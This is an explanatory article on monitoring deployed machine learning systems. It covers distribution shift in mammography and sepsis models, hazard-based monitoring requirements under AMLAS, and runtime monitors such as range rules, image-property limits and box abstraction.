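# Monitoring machine learning systems after deployment: safety requirements, fallbacks and checks by domain

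## Why a released model needs watching, and the terms used

Monitoring a machine learning system after deployment means measuring how it behaves in real use and acting when the measurements show a problem. A machine learning model learns its behaviour from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer, and its developers test it before release on examples they kept out of training. Good test results are a guide to new cases only to the extent that those cases resemble the test cases. Hospitals, roads and offices change, so someone has to keep checking whether new cases still resemble the test cases.

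Breast screening in north-east Scotland shows why a released model needs watching. Mia, made by Kheiron Medical Technologies, takes the four standard X-ray views from a screening visit and computes a score between 0 and 1. A score at or above a threshold means the woman should come back for further examination. The product carried a CE mark, which indicates compliance with European Union rules, and its developer had tested it on images from four makes of X-ray machine. De Vries and colleagues, in *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance*, ran it on 55,916 screens from three years of past images at the NHS Grampian screening service. At the vendor's standard threshold, Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women, compared with the 5.0% the service had recalled. The vendor used local data to set a higher threshold, and the recall rate fell. But on four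 of the five X-ray machines, the monthly rate jumped at a particular date, from between 8% and 13% to between 24% and 39%.

Nobody had updated the AI, but the headers of the image files showed that each jump coincided with an upgrade of the X-ray machine's own software from version 1.7 to version 1.8. The machines were upgraded at different times, so a change in the women attending is an unlikely cause. The upgrade roughly tripled the AI's recall rate, while the first human reader's accuracy hardly changed and, if anything, improved slightly. The vendor eventually computed separate thresholds for images from before the upgrade (0.2712) and after it (0.4319). The AI was run on stored images, so no woman was harmed, but a clinic using Mia to screen patients would have seen the same jump.

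Google's mammography system had a similar problem after a much bigger test. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, first evaluated it on past screens of 115,973 women. It flagged 54.1% of cancers, against 43.7% for the first human reader, and its false alarms stayed within a margin agreed beforehand. They then ran it in *shadow mode*, on live inputs but with no influence on care, at 12 London sites. It flagged 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the human first readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The scores still ranked cancers above healthy breasts about as well as before. The problem was the threshold, which was based on images from around 2016, whereas the women, machines and readers in the live test were from 2023. After about two weeks the investigators reset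 the threshold, and the rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. They had aimed for a rate at most two percentage points above the human first reader's, so the reset worked at one service but fell well short at the other.

### Kinds of change

Here, x is a model's input and y is the correct answer, or *ground truth*. Training data come from some joint distribution P(x, y), and *distribution shift* is any difference between that distribution and the one the model's data come from in use. Since P(x, y) equals both P(x)P(y|x) and P(y)P(x|y), the difference can be in any of these factors. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 academic and practitioner sources, gives the common names for these shifts.

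In an input shift (also called data drift or covariate drift), the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes while the right answer for any given input stays the same. The Scottish upgrade is an example, because it slightly changed the images but not the breasts being imaged.

In a shift of outcomes (label drift, or prior probability shift), P(y) changes, so some outcome becomes more or less common. This matters even if the model's error rates stay the same. With its recalibrated thresholds, Mia flagged 5,896 screens in the Scottish test data, of which 277, about one in 21, were cancers. If cancer became half as common and nothing else changed, the figure would be about one in 42, and a recall would be weaker evidence that a woman had cancer. Naveed and colleagues define label drift by the model's predictions rather than the true outcomes, presumably because operators can observe the predictions.

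*Concept drift* is a change in P(y|x), the relation between inputs and the correct answer. For example, a pattern of card purchases that used to be legitimate becomes a sign of fraud once thieves adopt it.

Broken data pipelines belong on the same list, though they can occur without any change in the world. For example, if a laboratory starts reporting a blood value in new units and the conversion step doesn't account for the change, the model could receive numbers ten times too large.

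Real episodes tend to mix these kinds of shift. The Epic Sepsis Model scores hospital patients for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted its alerts before and after COVID-19 arrived. The share of patients who triggered an alert on a given day rose from 9% three weeks before the first case to 21% three weeks after it. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, which left fewer and sicker patients, so the inputs had shifted and the outcomes probably had too. The alert counts cannot show whether the link between vital signs and sepsis also changed. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, and some of the extra alerts may well have been right.

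A shift can also be present as soon as a model is deployed. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the National Academies, the US scientific advisory body, traces many mismatches to the training data. Developers may have collected little data for some operating conditions, or used simulations where real data were scarce. Training also tends to reduce average error by allowing larger errors on rare cases. This becomes a problem when those cases become common, as when a model from a university hospital is used for military veterans or rural patients. The 47.7% recall rate in Scotland resulted from a mismatch that was present from the start, since Kheiron had never evaluated Mia on that model of X-ray machine.

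### Why the correct answer is missing when it matters

Continuing to score the model against confirmed outcomes could detect all of this, but in breast screening those outcomes take more than three years to collect. Kelly and colleagues counted a woman as healthy only after follow-up that reached her next screen, and used a 39-month window to include cancers that appeared between screens. They could not wait that long to find out whether their threshold was wrong, so they watched the recall rate instead.

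Besides arriving late, labels cost money when an expert has to produce them, and many outputs of a language model have no agreed reference answer. Sometimes using the system makes it impossible to check whether it was right. If an alert leads a doctor to give antibiotics early and the patient never develops sepsis, nobody can say whether the alert was false or the treatment worked. Rare outcomes are also hard to monitor. The London deployment included 9,266 women over roughly two months and yielded 73 screen-detected cancers, too few to compare groups of women with any confidence. Kelly and colleagues estimate that a fair test of a single subgroup needs 150 to 200 such cancers, or some 10,000 to 15,000 examinations.

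Operators therefore use proxies, such as statistics of the inputs or the mix of the model's outputs. A proxy can show that something has changed, but it is much weaker evidence of whether the change is for the worse. For example, a rising recall rate in cancer screening could come from more false alarms or from more cancers found.

### Three timescales, and who acts on each

Monitoring can be divided by how quickly someone must respond. The *provider* is the organisation that develops a system and places it on the market, and the *deployer* is the one that uses it, here a hospital or screening service.

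Usually only the system itself can act within milliseconds or seconds of an input arriving. A *runtime monitor* is a component that checks the model's inputs, internal state or outputs during operation and can trigger a *fallback*, which is whatever the system does in place of its normal output. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) presents COMPOSER, a sepsis model that labels unfamiliar patients "indeterminate" and makes no prediction for them. The National Academies recommend that a vehicle whose cameras cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead slow down and move closer, which is safer and improves the view. A vehicle that cannot continue needs a *minimal risk condition*, a stable state such as being stopped in a safe place off the road.

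An *out-of-distribution* (OOD) input is unlike the training data, whether or not the model gets it right. If a particular model fails on an input, that input is *out-of-model-scope* (OMS) for that model, even if it resembles the training data.

Some faults are hard to find in any single case. There is nothing wrong with a mammogram from an upgraded machine, and the Scottish problem showed up only in monthly rates. Statistics collected over weeks can reveal such faults, but the London recall rates varied so much from week to week that a modest drift could easily have gone unnoticed. Detecting a slower decline requires even longer records. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* tested a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008–2010 on patients from 2017–2019. Per 100 admissions, the model missed one more case of sepsis and raised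 seven more false alarms than it had on patients from 2008–2010.

At this pace, the deployer is usually the first who can act. The University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, because nurses had reported getting too many. But stopping a system is easier than repairing it. In Scotland the vendor computed the new thresholds, and de Vries and colleagues doubt that many screening centres have the data or skill to do so themselves. In *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues advise hospitals to set up a governance committee with mixed expertise and to run the monitoring with the developer.

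Over months or years, or after a large event, the original requirements may no longer fit. Even a perfectly accurate sepsis model could have left Michigan with a problem because, as Wong and colleagues point out, many hospitals' procedures after an alert assume a bacterial infection. Even with its best thresholds, Mia recalled 13.0% of women, while the British standard for screening with two readers is under 9%. Someone has to decide whether the software should ever read alone, because no drift statistic can determine that. De Vries and colleagues thought it better combined with a human reader. Such decisions fall to the provider and the regulator. According to *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, the EU's Medical Device Regulation makes the manufacturer responsible for *post-market monitoring*, the systematic collection and review of data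 on a product in use. Duties elsewhere vary by country and sector.

### What there is to monitor

The division of labour is not fully settled. When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked practitioners about it in 2025, they raised "who is responsible for monitoring?" as an open question. They were also unsure how often to monitor, and one participant asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" NIST's report on the exercise, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), sorts monitoring into six categories. The breast screening examples in the right-hand column are illustrations and do not come from NIST.

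| Category | What it measures | In breast screening |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Recall rate after an X-ray upgrade |
| Operational | Whether the infrastructure gives consistent service | Minutes from X-ray to finished AI reading |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact, including transparency and output quality | Whether readers ignore the AI's recalls |
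| Security | Exposure to attack and misuse | Tampering with image files |
| Compliance | Adherence to laws, standards and guidelines | Use on patients outside the approved group |
| Large-scale impacts | Wide downstream effects on people | Cancer deaths across a region |

Most of what follows covers functionality and human factors. The two belong together because many fallbacks hand the case to a person, and a person who has already seen forty false alarms that day is unreliable.

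NIST developed the categories by collecting and sorting opinion. Its staff drafted a scheme from 23 papers, with three language models helping to classify the abstracts. They then held three online workshops in April and May 2025: one for federal agencies, one for invited outside experts and a large one with 157 attendees. They also extended the reading to 87 papers, and two reviewers coded the workshop statements by theme. This is a reasonable way to find out what practitioners worry about, but it does not test whether any monitoring method works. Rao and colleagues describe best practices, validated methods and even a common vocabulary as still "nascent". Workshop participants complained that they had no standards to monitor against and no clear plan for what to do after finding an anomaly. The report concentrates on generative AI, and older fields such as aviation have more to draw on,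 but neither mammography study had an existing rule for deciding when a threshold is out of date.

### Characteristics of a safe deployed system

The cases so far suggest what a system needs for people to rely on it after release. Later sections explain how to meet each requirement and check that it has been met.

- It has stated limits. These include an *operational design domain* (ODD), the conditions under which the system is meant to work, and its *deployment assumptions*, the things that must be true in operation for the safety evidence to hold. "The X-ray machines run software version 1.7" turned out to be a deployment assumption in Scotland, and nobody had known to write it down.
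- It detects when it has left those limits. The detection will be imperfect, since, as the National Academies warn, a detector that relies on machine learning to recognise fog or darkness makes errors of its own.
- It has a fallback that someone has tested. Google's system could not process every woman's images, so the screening services would still have needed a human second reader on call.
- People can stop it, quickly and without the vendor's permission, as Michigan's hospital did.
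- It keeps usable records. Without the software version in the image headers, de Vries and colleagues would have had a threefold jump and no explanation.
- Its safety evidence changes as use teaches more. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, and parts of that argument rest on guesses at the time of release. Engineers can test a novelty detector only on novelties they have thought of, and the National Academies observe that nobody can check before deployment whether those resemble the ones to come. They therefore call for an "outer loop" in which operators collect what the system failed to recognise, and developers retrain it and extend its design to cope.

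## Deriving monitoring requirements from hazards

Nobody monitored the X-ray machines' software version in Scotland because nobody knew that it mattered. Safety engineers look for such conditions by working backwards from harm. They begin with what could hurt someone, work out what the model must do to prevent it, and then ask what has to stay true for the model to keep doing it. The procedure has five steps:

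1. Name the *hazard*, a potential source of harm, such as a car driving past a stop sign.
2. Write a system safety requirement, which states what the whole system must do to keep the risk acceptable.
3. Allocate part of that requirement to the model, in a form that engineers can measure.
4. List the deployment assumptions behind the evidence that the model meets its part.
5. Give each assumption a monitor, or write down why it has none.

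AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York, covers this topic in detail. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) set out the first version in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, and Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) revised it in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*. Its six stages are scoping, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. At each stage, engineers fill in a template for one part of the model's safety case. The method covers only the machine learning component, and mainly models trained on labelled examples rather than language models. A safety case for a whole car or hospital service needs something wider, such as the whole-system argument that Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) propose in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*.

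### From a missed stop sign to a measurable requirement

The worked example in the 2025 paper is a detector that finds road signs in a self-driving car's camera images. In each video frame, it draws a box around every object and labels it. If the detector misses a stop sign, the car may enter a junction at speed. If it reports a sign that isn't there, the car may brake for no reason and another vehicle may hit it from behind. If it gets a sign's location wrong, the car could stop on the main carriageway of a motorway for a sign meant for traffic leaving it.

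Engineers start from an acceptable number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, which could come from comparison with a careful and competent human driver. The number of stop signs a car meets in 1,000 miles then gives the acceptable chance of missing any one of them. But the camera captures each sign in many frames, so the engineers also work out how many of those frames need a correct detection. The distance at which detection must begin depends on the car's top speed and its worst-case braking. Paterson and colleagues arrive at three safety requirements for the detector:

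- **SR1:** It detects any stop sign on the planned path, in its correct location, in 95% of the frames in which a sign is within 80 metres.
- **SR2:** The probability of reporting a stop sign that does not exist is below 1% in each frame.
- **SR3:** It places each stop sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

The paper doesn't show the arithmetic behind these figures, but rough calculations show how much they depend on the rest of the car. A car that brakes gently, at 2 metres per second squared, needs about 80 metres to stop from 40 mph. From 60 mph it needs about 180 metres, so SR1 would be far too weak for a faster road. With a camera that takes 30 frames a second, SR2 would permit almost 18 phantom signs a minute. That is tolerable only if the car's decision software requires matching detections in several frames before it brakes.

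SR1 has a similar weakness. Fog that hides a sign in one frame will probably hide it in the next, so the chance of missing a sign ten times in a row could be far higher than if misses in different frames were independent. In that case it would be 0.05^10, or about one in ten trillion.

Developers also need the requirements expressed as a metric they can use in training and testing. Paterson and colleagues choose *mean average precision* (mAP), a score from 0 to 1 that combines how many of the real objects the detector finds, how many of its reports are right, and how well its boxes fit. The first machine learning requirement, MLR1, is an mAP of at least 0.90 for stop signs. The second, MLR2, requires this score to hold as six conditions vary: rain, fog, glare, ambient light, damage to the sign, and how much of the sign is blocked from view. The paper lists three or four levels for each condition,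 which gives 1,728 combinations. Developers are to collect images of every viable combination.

A single average can hide a poor balance between missed signs and false detections, so the engineers still have to show that a detector with an mAP of 0.90 also meets SR1, SR2 and SR3. A car also cannot check MLR1 as it drives, because calculating mAP requires labelled images and the images it captures have no labels.

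With simpler sensors, a safety requirement can translate almost directly into a monitor. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a factory robot that must not collide with people. Its monitor compares the robot's braking distance with the distance to the nearest obstacle that a laser detects. A laser is not enough for a car's emergency brake, because it cannot tell a pedestrian from a moving vehicle, and a car that stopped for everything would be little use. No simple rule on raw camera pixels can pick out a pedestrian either. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that engineers have to monitor the model itself, through its inputs, internal activations or outputs.

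### The deployment assumptions log

Before deployment, engineers test the detector under the conditions in MLR2. For fog, they can add artificial fog to the test images and increase its strength, ε, until the detector fails. In the 2025 paper's illustrative plot, mAP drops below 0.90 once ε passes 0.5. Paterson and colleagues say the robustness requirement can count as met if fog in normal operation is expected to stay below 0.5. The safety case then depends on the deployment assumption that fog stays below that level.

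In the last stage of AMLAS, engineers record such assumptions in a *deployment assumptions log*. The log covers the computer that will run the model, the sensors, the software libraries and the inputs the model is likely to receive. It also includes a strategy for detecting when the model is outside its safe scope. The engineers then compare the real platform with the log and run integration tests on the platform.

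The stop-sign example shows why tests on the developers' own machines are not enough. The developers use TensorFlow, a standard machine learning library, but the car's computer needs a lighter version that stores the model's weights at lower precision. The model in the car therefore differs slightly from the one they tested, even though the computer is the one they planned for. They rerun the verification tests on the car's hardware to check that SR1, SR2 and SR3 still hold. Hawkins and colleagues also suggest shadow deployment and hardware-in-the-loop testing, in which real components run in a simulated world. They warn that simulators often neglect sensor noise, such as reflections in the laser scanners on many self-driving cars.

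The safety case for deployment then makes three claims: differences between the planned and actual platform do not undermine safety; the integration tests are sufficient and the system passed them; and somebody will manage any violation of an assumption acceptably for as long as the system is in use. Reports and test results support the first two. For the third, Paterson and colleagues suggest using the log as evidence that the monitoring requirements are complete and correct. This is the weakest part of the argument, because a log can show that every listed assumption has a monitor but not that the list is complete.

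A log for the stop-sign detector might contain the entries below. The assumptions follow from the example, and the right-hand column illustrates the fifth step.

| Assumption | Monitor, or reason for having none |
|---|---|
| The car's camera produces images like those in the training data | Check the camera's model and software version at every start |
| The car can stop within 80 metres | Cap the speed and check the brakes for faults |
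| All signs are of the UK types the detector learned | Compare the car's position with a map of the approved area |
| Several frames must agree before the car brakes | None while driving, because only a software release can change this and integration tests cover each release |
| Nothing covers more than half of a sign | None while driving, because the car cannot inspect a sign it has missed; engineers compare its detections with mapped signs every week |
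| Fog stays below ε = 0.5 | Visibility monitor |

The 2021 guidance has a different document at this point, an *erroneous behaviour log*. Engineers use it to predict the model's mistakes and the faulty inputs it will receive, so that they can design the rest of the system to cope. For example, a detector may lose sight of a pedestrian for a few frames when something passes in front of them. The car can safely ignore this gap because the pedestrian is still there. Both logs are worth keeping because a model will make some mistakes even when every assumption holds.

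### Writing the fog requirement

Hawkins and colleagues give a simple example of monitoring an assumption. A pedestrian detector is meant only for daylight, so the car measures the light level and hands control to the driver if the level falls too low. The example doesn't specify how quickly the handover must happen or what the car does if the light sensor breaks.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and other physical systems, gives a fuller list of what each monitored condition needs: a stated assumption, a signal with an update rate, a threshold, a response with a deadline, and an authority responsible for confirming or resolving the event. Monitors can fail through stale data, wrong thresholds, outages or so many alerts that people stop reading them. The requirement therefore needs a sixth field for what happens when the monitor fails.

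The 2025 AMLAS paper does not write a monitoring requirement for fog, and its plot does not supply a usable threshold. ε is a setting in a model of fog, which no sensor on a car can measure. Engineers would have to relate it to real visibility, perhaps by filming stop signs in natural fog beside a visibility meter and finding the point at which the detector does as badly as it did at 0.5. Suppose that point turns out to be a visibility of 150 metres. The full requirement could then look like this, with all values invented for illustration:

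| Field | Fog requirement for the stop-sign detector |
|---|---|
| Assumption | Visibility is above 150 metres, so the detector meets MLR1 and the car can rely on SR1 |
| Signal and update rate | Visibility ahead, from a dedicated fog sensor, ten times a second |
| Threshold | Five readings in a row below 200 metres |
| Response and deadline | Begin slowing to 20 mph within half a second; reach a minimal risk condition within two minutes unless visibility is back above 250 metres |
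| Responsible authority | The car's safety controller acts without asking anyone; a remote supervisor approves the return to normal speed |
| If the monitor fails | Half a second without a valid reading counts as thick fog; the check runs on board and needs no network |

These values depend on one another. At 40 mph a car covers about 18 metres a second. Suppose the monitor took one reading a second, waited for three low readings and then needed another second to respond. The car could drive about 70 metres into a fog bank before it began to slow, which is nearly the full detection range SR1 requires. With the values in the table, it could drive about 18 metres.

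The gap between 150 and 200 metres allows for sensor error, but it also means the car slows on some days when it could have driven normally. Slowing to 20 mph helps because the car then needs only about 20 metres to stop. This works only if the detector can find a sign 20 metres away in thicker fog, which engineers would also have to test.

An engineer can check the whole requirement before release. They can replay a recording of falling visibility and time the response, then unplug the fog sensor and see whether the car slows down.

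"Monitor the model for drift" gives the engineer nothing to test. It has no signal or threshold, and nobody has to act on it. With that instruction, a team at the Scottish screening service could have checked the age distribution of the women every quarter and complied fully while the AI's recall rate tripled. A testable version, again with illustrative numbers, might read:

*Every Monday, the screening office calculates the share of women the AI recalled on each X-ray machine over the previous four weeks. If the share is more than one and a half times that machine's baseline, or if the data are missing, the lead radiologist stops using the AI on that machine within one working day. The AI stays off until the vendor has explained the change and the radiologist has approved its return.*

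This version has the same six fields, but its deadline is a day rather than half a second. Its assumption is that the machine's images still suit the AI's threshold.

Hazard analysis can also show where monitoring is unnecessary. In the stop-sign example, missing the sign at 200 metres hardly matters if the detector finds it by 80 metres. Ferreira and colleagues describe earlier work on a self-driving car, where obstacle detector errors were dangerous only at certain speeds and distances from other vehicles. They suggest building monitors specifically for those conditions, though they knew of nobody who had tried this for machine learning monitors.

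### Checking whether the requirements are still right

Everything so far assumes that the engineers identified the right hazards. Paterson and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of monitoring. *Online monitoring* continuously evaluates the model in use against its safety requirements, and the system switches to another component or mode if the model does not meet them. When labels are unavailable, it usually tracks assumptions and proxies, as the fog monitor does. *Offline monitoring* checks whether changes in the surroundings or the organisation have made the requirements themselves unsuitable.

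One example of offline monitoring involves Paige Prostate Suite, software that examines digitised slides of prostate biopsies. It labels a slide as suspicious or not, marks the most suspicious point, maps where in the tissue the cancer appears to be, and grades any cancer it finds. Its cancer-detection module had approval in the US, the UK and Europe, but in *A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis*, Jia, Verrill and colleagues (2025) looked for new hazards that might appear when a hospital used the software. They mapped the steps from biopsy to diagnosis at an NHS hospital. A team of clinicians, machine learning specialists and safety engineers then asked what would happen if each flow of information were missing, unwanted, early, late or incorrect.

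They found eight hazards. Some were obvious, such as missing a cancer or delivering the result late. Others came from details of the display. For example, the software could correctly label a slide as cancerous but shade only part of the tumour. The slide would pass a slide-level accuracy test, but the pathologist could see too low a figure for the tumour's length, because the software calculates it from the shaded area.

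Paterson and colleagues present the partly shaded tumour as a new hazard that nobody identified during design. Jia and colleagues are more cautious, calling it a "more refined" definition of a hazard when they compare it with the development-stage analysis, and rating the risk as minor.

The hospital's privacy rules provide a clearer example of a risk that depends on the site. The hospital did not want Paige's software to have access to patients' identities, so the hospital's systems removed them from the slides and matched the results to patients afterwards. This meant that results could be matched to the wrong patient. As a safeguard, the hospital's laboratory system generates a unique link for each patient, which the pathologist uses to open the results.

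A runtime monitor on the model would not have detected either problem, because both depend on what happens to the model's output. Someone has to go through the workflow again with the people who use the system. That review needs an owner and a date, and it should also take place after any incident or change in the workflow.

Browning, Colling and colleagues have since published results from the same project, covering 1,613 cases at three specialist NHS centres. Pathologists reported 1,049 of these with AI assistance. In one part of the study, pathologists saw the AI's output only after making their own assessment, and then changed the diagnosis or grade for 21 of 386 patients. For five of those patients, the change could have affected treatment. The University of Oxford announced the findings as a milestone in *Study shows AI can be safely deployed in NHS prostate cancer diagnosis* (2026).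 The findings are encouraging, but each site connected the software to its systems differently, so a fourth hospital would still need to do its own hazard analysis.

### Why practitioners found this difficult

In principle, each monitor traces back to a hazard. Heyn, Knauss and colleagues report in *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023) that many practitioners could not make that connection. They interviewed ten people for 60 to 90 minutes each. Eight worked at five companies, in fields such as cars, telecommunications and industrial cameras, and two were academics with industry experience. The team sorted the interviewees' statements into 17 challenges in six groups and discussed the themes with 13 researchers, three of whom had been interviewees.

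One obstacle was that nobody had a failure model. In ordinary software, engineers can trace how a fault in one part spreads until the system does something dangerous, and then put a check along the path. Four interviewees said they could see only the model's inputs and outputs. One, who worked on automated driving, could not tell whether an error came from classification, planning or execution, partly because the supplier refused to disclose the details.

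Five interviewees also had trouble defining metrics or thresholds for a monitor. Many models produce a confidence score, but a score of 0.8 is of little use as a threshold if nobody has measured how often the model is wrong at 0.8.

The requirements for training data were also vague. They included images with a road in them, or "varying weather conditions", but not the kind of road or the amount of rain. Teams chose data by habit and experiment, and sometimes defined the design domain to fit the data they had. If nobody has defined the conditions the data cover, it is hard for a monitor to detect that a car has left them.

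The interviewees also got little help from safety standards. ISO 26262, the car industry's main standard for the safety of electronic systems, gives failure rates for hardware but only a development process for software. Companies often responded by treating the model as unsafe and relying on the monitor for safety. One interviewee objected that safety should come from the model and the monitor together. Monitors also used scarce computing power in the car, and a second check could reject some correct detections.

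Heyn and colleagues conducted only ten interviews, with participants suggested by contacts at the companies, so their study cannot show how common these problems were. Still, they sensibly advise companies to limit supplier secrecy, tie confidence scores to measured performance, select data systematically, and divide the safety requirements between the model and its monitor.

Engineers now have better guidance on some of this. The 2025 version of AMLAS includes the assumptions log, and its stop-sign example replaces "varying weather" with listed levels of rain and fog. Engineers can also copy from published safety cases, including one for a wildfire alert system and one, by an independent team, for a pedestrian emergency brake. NHS guidance and ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles, also draw on AMLAS. Suppliers need not be secretive either, since two of Paige's staff helped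 write the prostate safety case.

Paterson and colleagues list three open questions: how to define precise metrics for machine learning safety requirements, how to justify data requirements on safety grounds, and how to build monitors that keep the requirements and test evidence valid throughout a system's life. Researchers are also still working out how to show that an ODD is complete. This matters because a condition missing from the ODD will probably be missing from the log too. Paterson and colleagues are still evaluating AMLAS through case studies. The published applications show that engineers can use the method, but not yet that it reduces accidents.

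## Checking inputs and outputs while the system runs

A runtime monitor has to accept or reject each output without knowing the right answer, so it too relies on a proxy. *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems*, by Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues, calls this proxy a surrogate. An operational design domain (ODD) monitor checks the operating conditions, an out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor checks whether the input resembles the training data, and an out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitor checks for signs that the model is wrong about that input.

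Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, built one monitor of each kind for the same model, which makes the monitors easy to compare. The model draws a box around the runway in an image from a landing aircraft, so that other software can work out the aircraft's position. It is a small version of YOLOv5, a widely used object detector. The team trained it on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways, generated with Google Earth Studio.

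### Range rules for operating conditions

The ODD for the runway detector has four conditions. The runway has distinctive markings, the aircraft is inside the normal approach cone of exactly one runway, nothing hides the runway, and the weather is clear daylight. The ODD monitor covers the approach cone. It assumes that satellite navigation and motion sensors supply the aircraft's position and attitude, and it checks six ranges:

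| Quantity | Allowed range |
|---|---|
| Distance along the approach track | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles |
| Vertical path angle | −3.8° to −2.2° |
| Lateral path angle | −4° to 4° |
| Roll | −10° to 10° |
| Pitch | −8° to 0° |
| Yaw | −10° to 10° |

If any value is out of range, the monitor rejects the image before the model processes it.

Engineers can read and test such rules, and sometimes they can estimate how effective they are. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) gives the example of a component whose scope is limited to Germany. If half of all out-of-scope uses happen abroad and a location check detects 99% of those, the check catches 49.5% of all out-of-scope uses, and engineers can include that figure in a safety case. The paper argues that they cannot calculate an absolute figure like this for more advanced detectors,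 because nobody has a representative sample of everything outside a system's scope.

Range rules cover only conditions that engineers have listed and can measure. The runway dataset has no weather records, so this monitor could not check for clear weather and would pass a foggy image taken from a correct position. Some of the training data also fell outside the ODD. Only 64% of the dataset's 12,212 training images came from inside the approach cone, and Dario and colleagues had to discard the rest.

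### Quantile limits on image properties

The OOD monitor compares simple properties of each image with those of the training images:

1. For every training image, calculate the brightness, the colour saturation, the entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges.
2. Fit a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities with a fixed minimum and maximum, to the values of each property.
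3. Set limits that cut off the most extreme values, such as the outermost 1%.
4. In operation, calculate the same four properties for each new image, and reject the image if any of them is outside its limits.

Even a well-fitted monitor of this kind rejects some normal images. If the limits for each check cut off 1% at each end, up to 8% of the training images would fail at least one of the four checks. The monitor rejected 19.1% of the ordinary test images described below, presumably in part because the test runways looked slightly different from the 22 in the training set.

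These checks suit camera faults and changes in lighting, but they cannot identify what is in the picture. A lorry parked on the runway would hardly change an image's average brightness. One alternative is an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress images and rebuild them. If it rebuilds a new image badly, the image is probably unfamiliar. An autoencoder is more likely to detect unusual content, but Ferreira and colleagues warn that the images it rebuilds badly may not be the ones the monitored model handles badly.

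Many papers also use "OOD detection" for methods that examine the monitored model's internal values. Dario and colleagues classify these methods as OMS monitors, because an odd internal value could come from an unusual image or from the model processing an ordinary one incorrectly.

### Boxes around internal features

The OMS monitor uses *box abstraction*, a method from Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*. It records what the inside of a neural network normally looks like when the network is right:

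1. Run the trained network on its training data and record the values of the neurons in a layer near the output. Keep only the examples that the network classifies correctly.
2. For each class, group similar records into clusters.
3. Draw the tightest possible box around each cluster, by noting the lowest and highest value of every neuron.
4. When a new input arrives, see which class the network predicts. Accept the prediction if the layer's values fall inside one of that class's boxes, and reject it otherwise.

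Henzinger and colleagues illustrate this with a layer of two neurons. For one class, the training examples gave values from 0 to 0.04 on the first neuron and from 0.27 to 0.39 on the second. If the network predicts this class for a new input with values of 0.02 and 0.35, the monitor accepts the prediction. If the values are 0.20 and 0.35, the monitor rejects the prediction because 0.20 is outside the first neuron's range. It would also reject values of 0.40 and 0.50, which are within the other class's ranges but outside those of the predicted class.

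Checking a box takes only two comparisons per neuron, so the method is fast. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (2021) points out that a single box around scattered points contains a lot of empty space. Clustering matters because an abnormal input could land in that space and pass. Engineers can also enlarge the boxes to reduce false alarms, but the monitor then misses more errors.

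Building the boxes only from training examples the network got right helps a little. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, compared this method with using all the training examples, in 54 test scenarios. Leaving out the examples the network got wrong raised the average share of errors the monitor caught from 75% to 77%, while the share of its rejections that were real errors stayed at about 68%.

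For the runway detector, Dario and colleagues built the boxes from the features of each runway that the model correctly detected in training. Engineers who copy this design need a separate rule for images in which the model finds no runway, because there is then no detection to compare with the boxes.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a different test for a similar model. Engineers first identify the meaningful internal features that the model's final stage relies on. If those features are absent for a new image, the system discards the prediction, even if the image looks normal and the prediction has high confidence. The paper defines an image as "out-of-model-scope" when these features are missing, whereas the usual definition depends on whether the prediction is wrong.

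### Other ways to detect a likely error

The simplest OMS monitor is a confidence threshold. A classifier usually gives every class a score, and the softmax function rescales the scores so that they add up to 1. The monitor rejects any prediction whose top score is below, say, 0.9. This needs almost no computation, but softmax scores are not true probabilities and are often too high. Ferreira and colleagues report that refined versions of the score have shown promise at detecting unfamiliar inputs but seem to do worse at detecting actual errors.

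An ensemble is a group of models trained for the same task in different ways. If they disagree about an input, the system can reject it. The check misses mistakes that the models share. For example, models that have all learned from clear-weather images may give the same wrong answer in fog. Five models also need roughly five times the computing power of one, which a small aircraft or car may not have.

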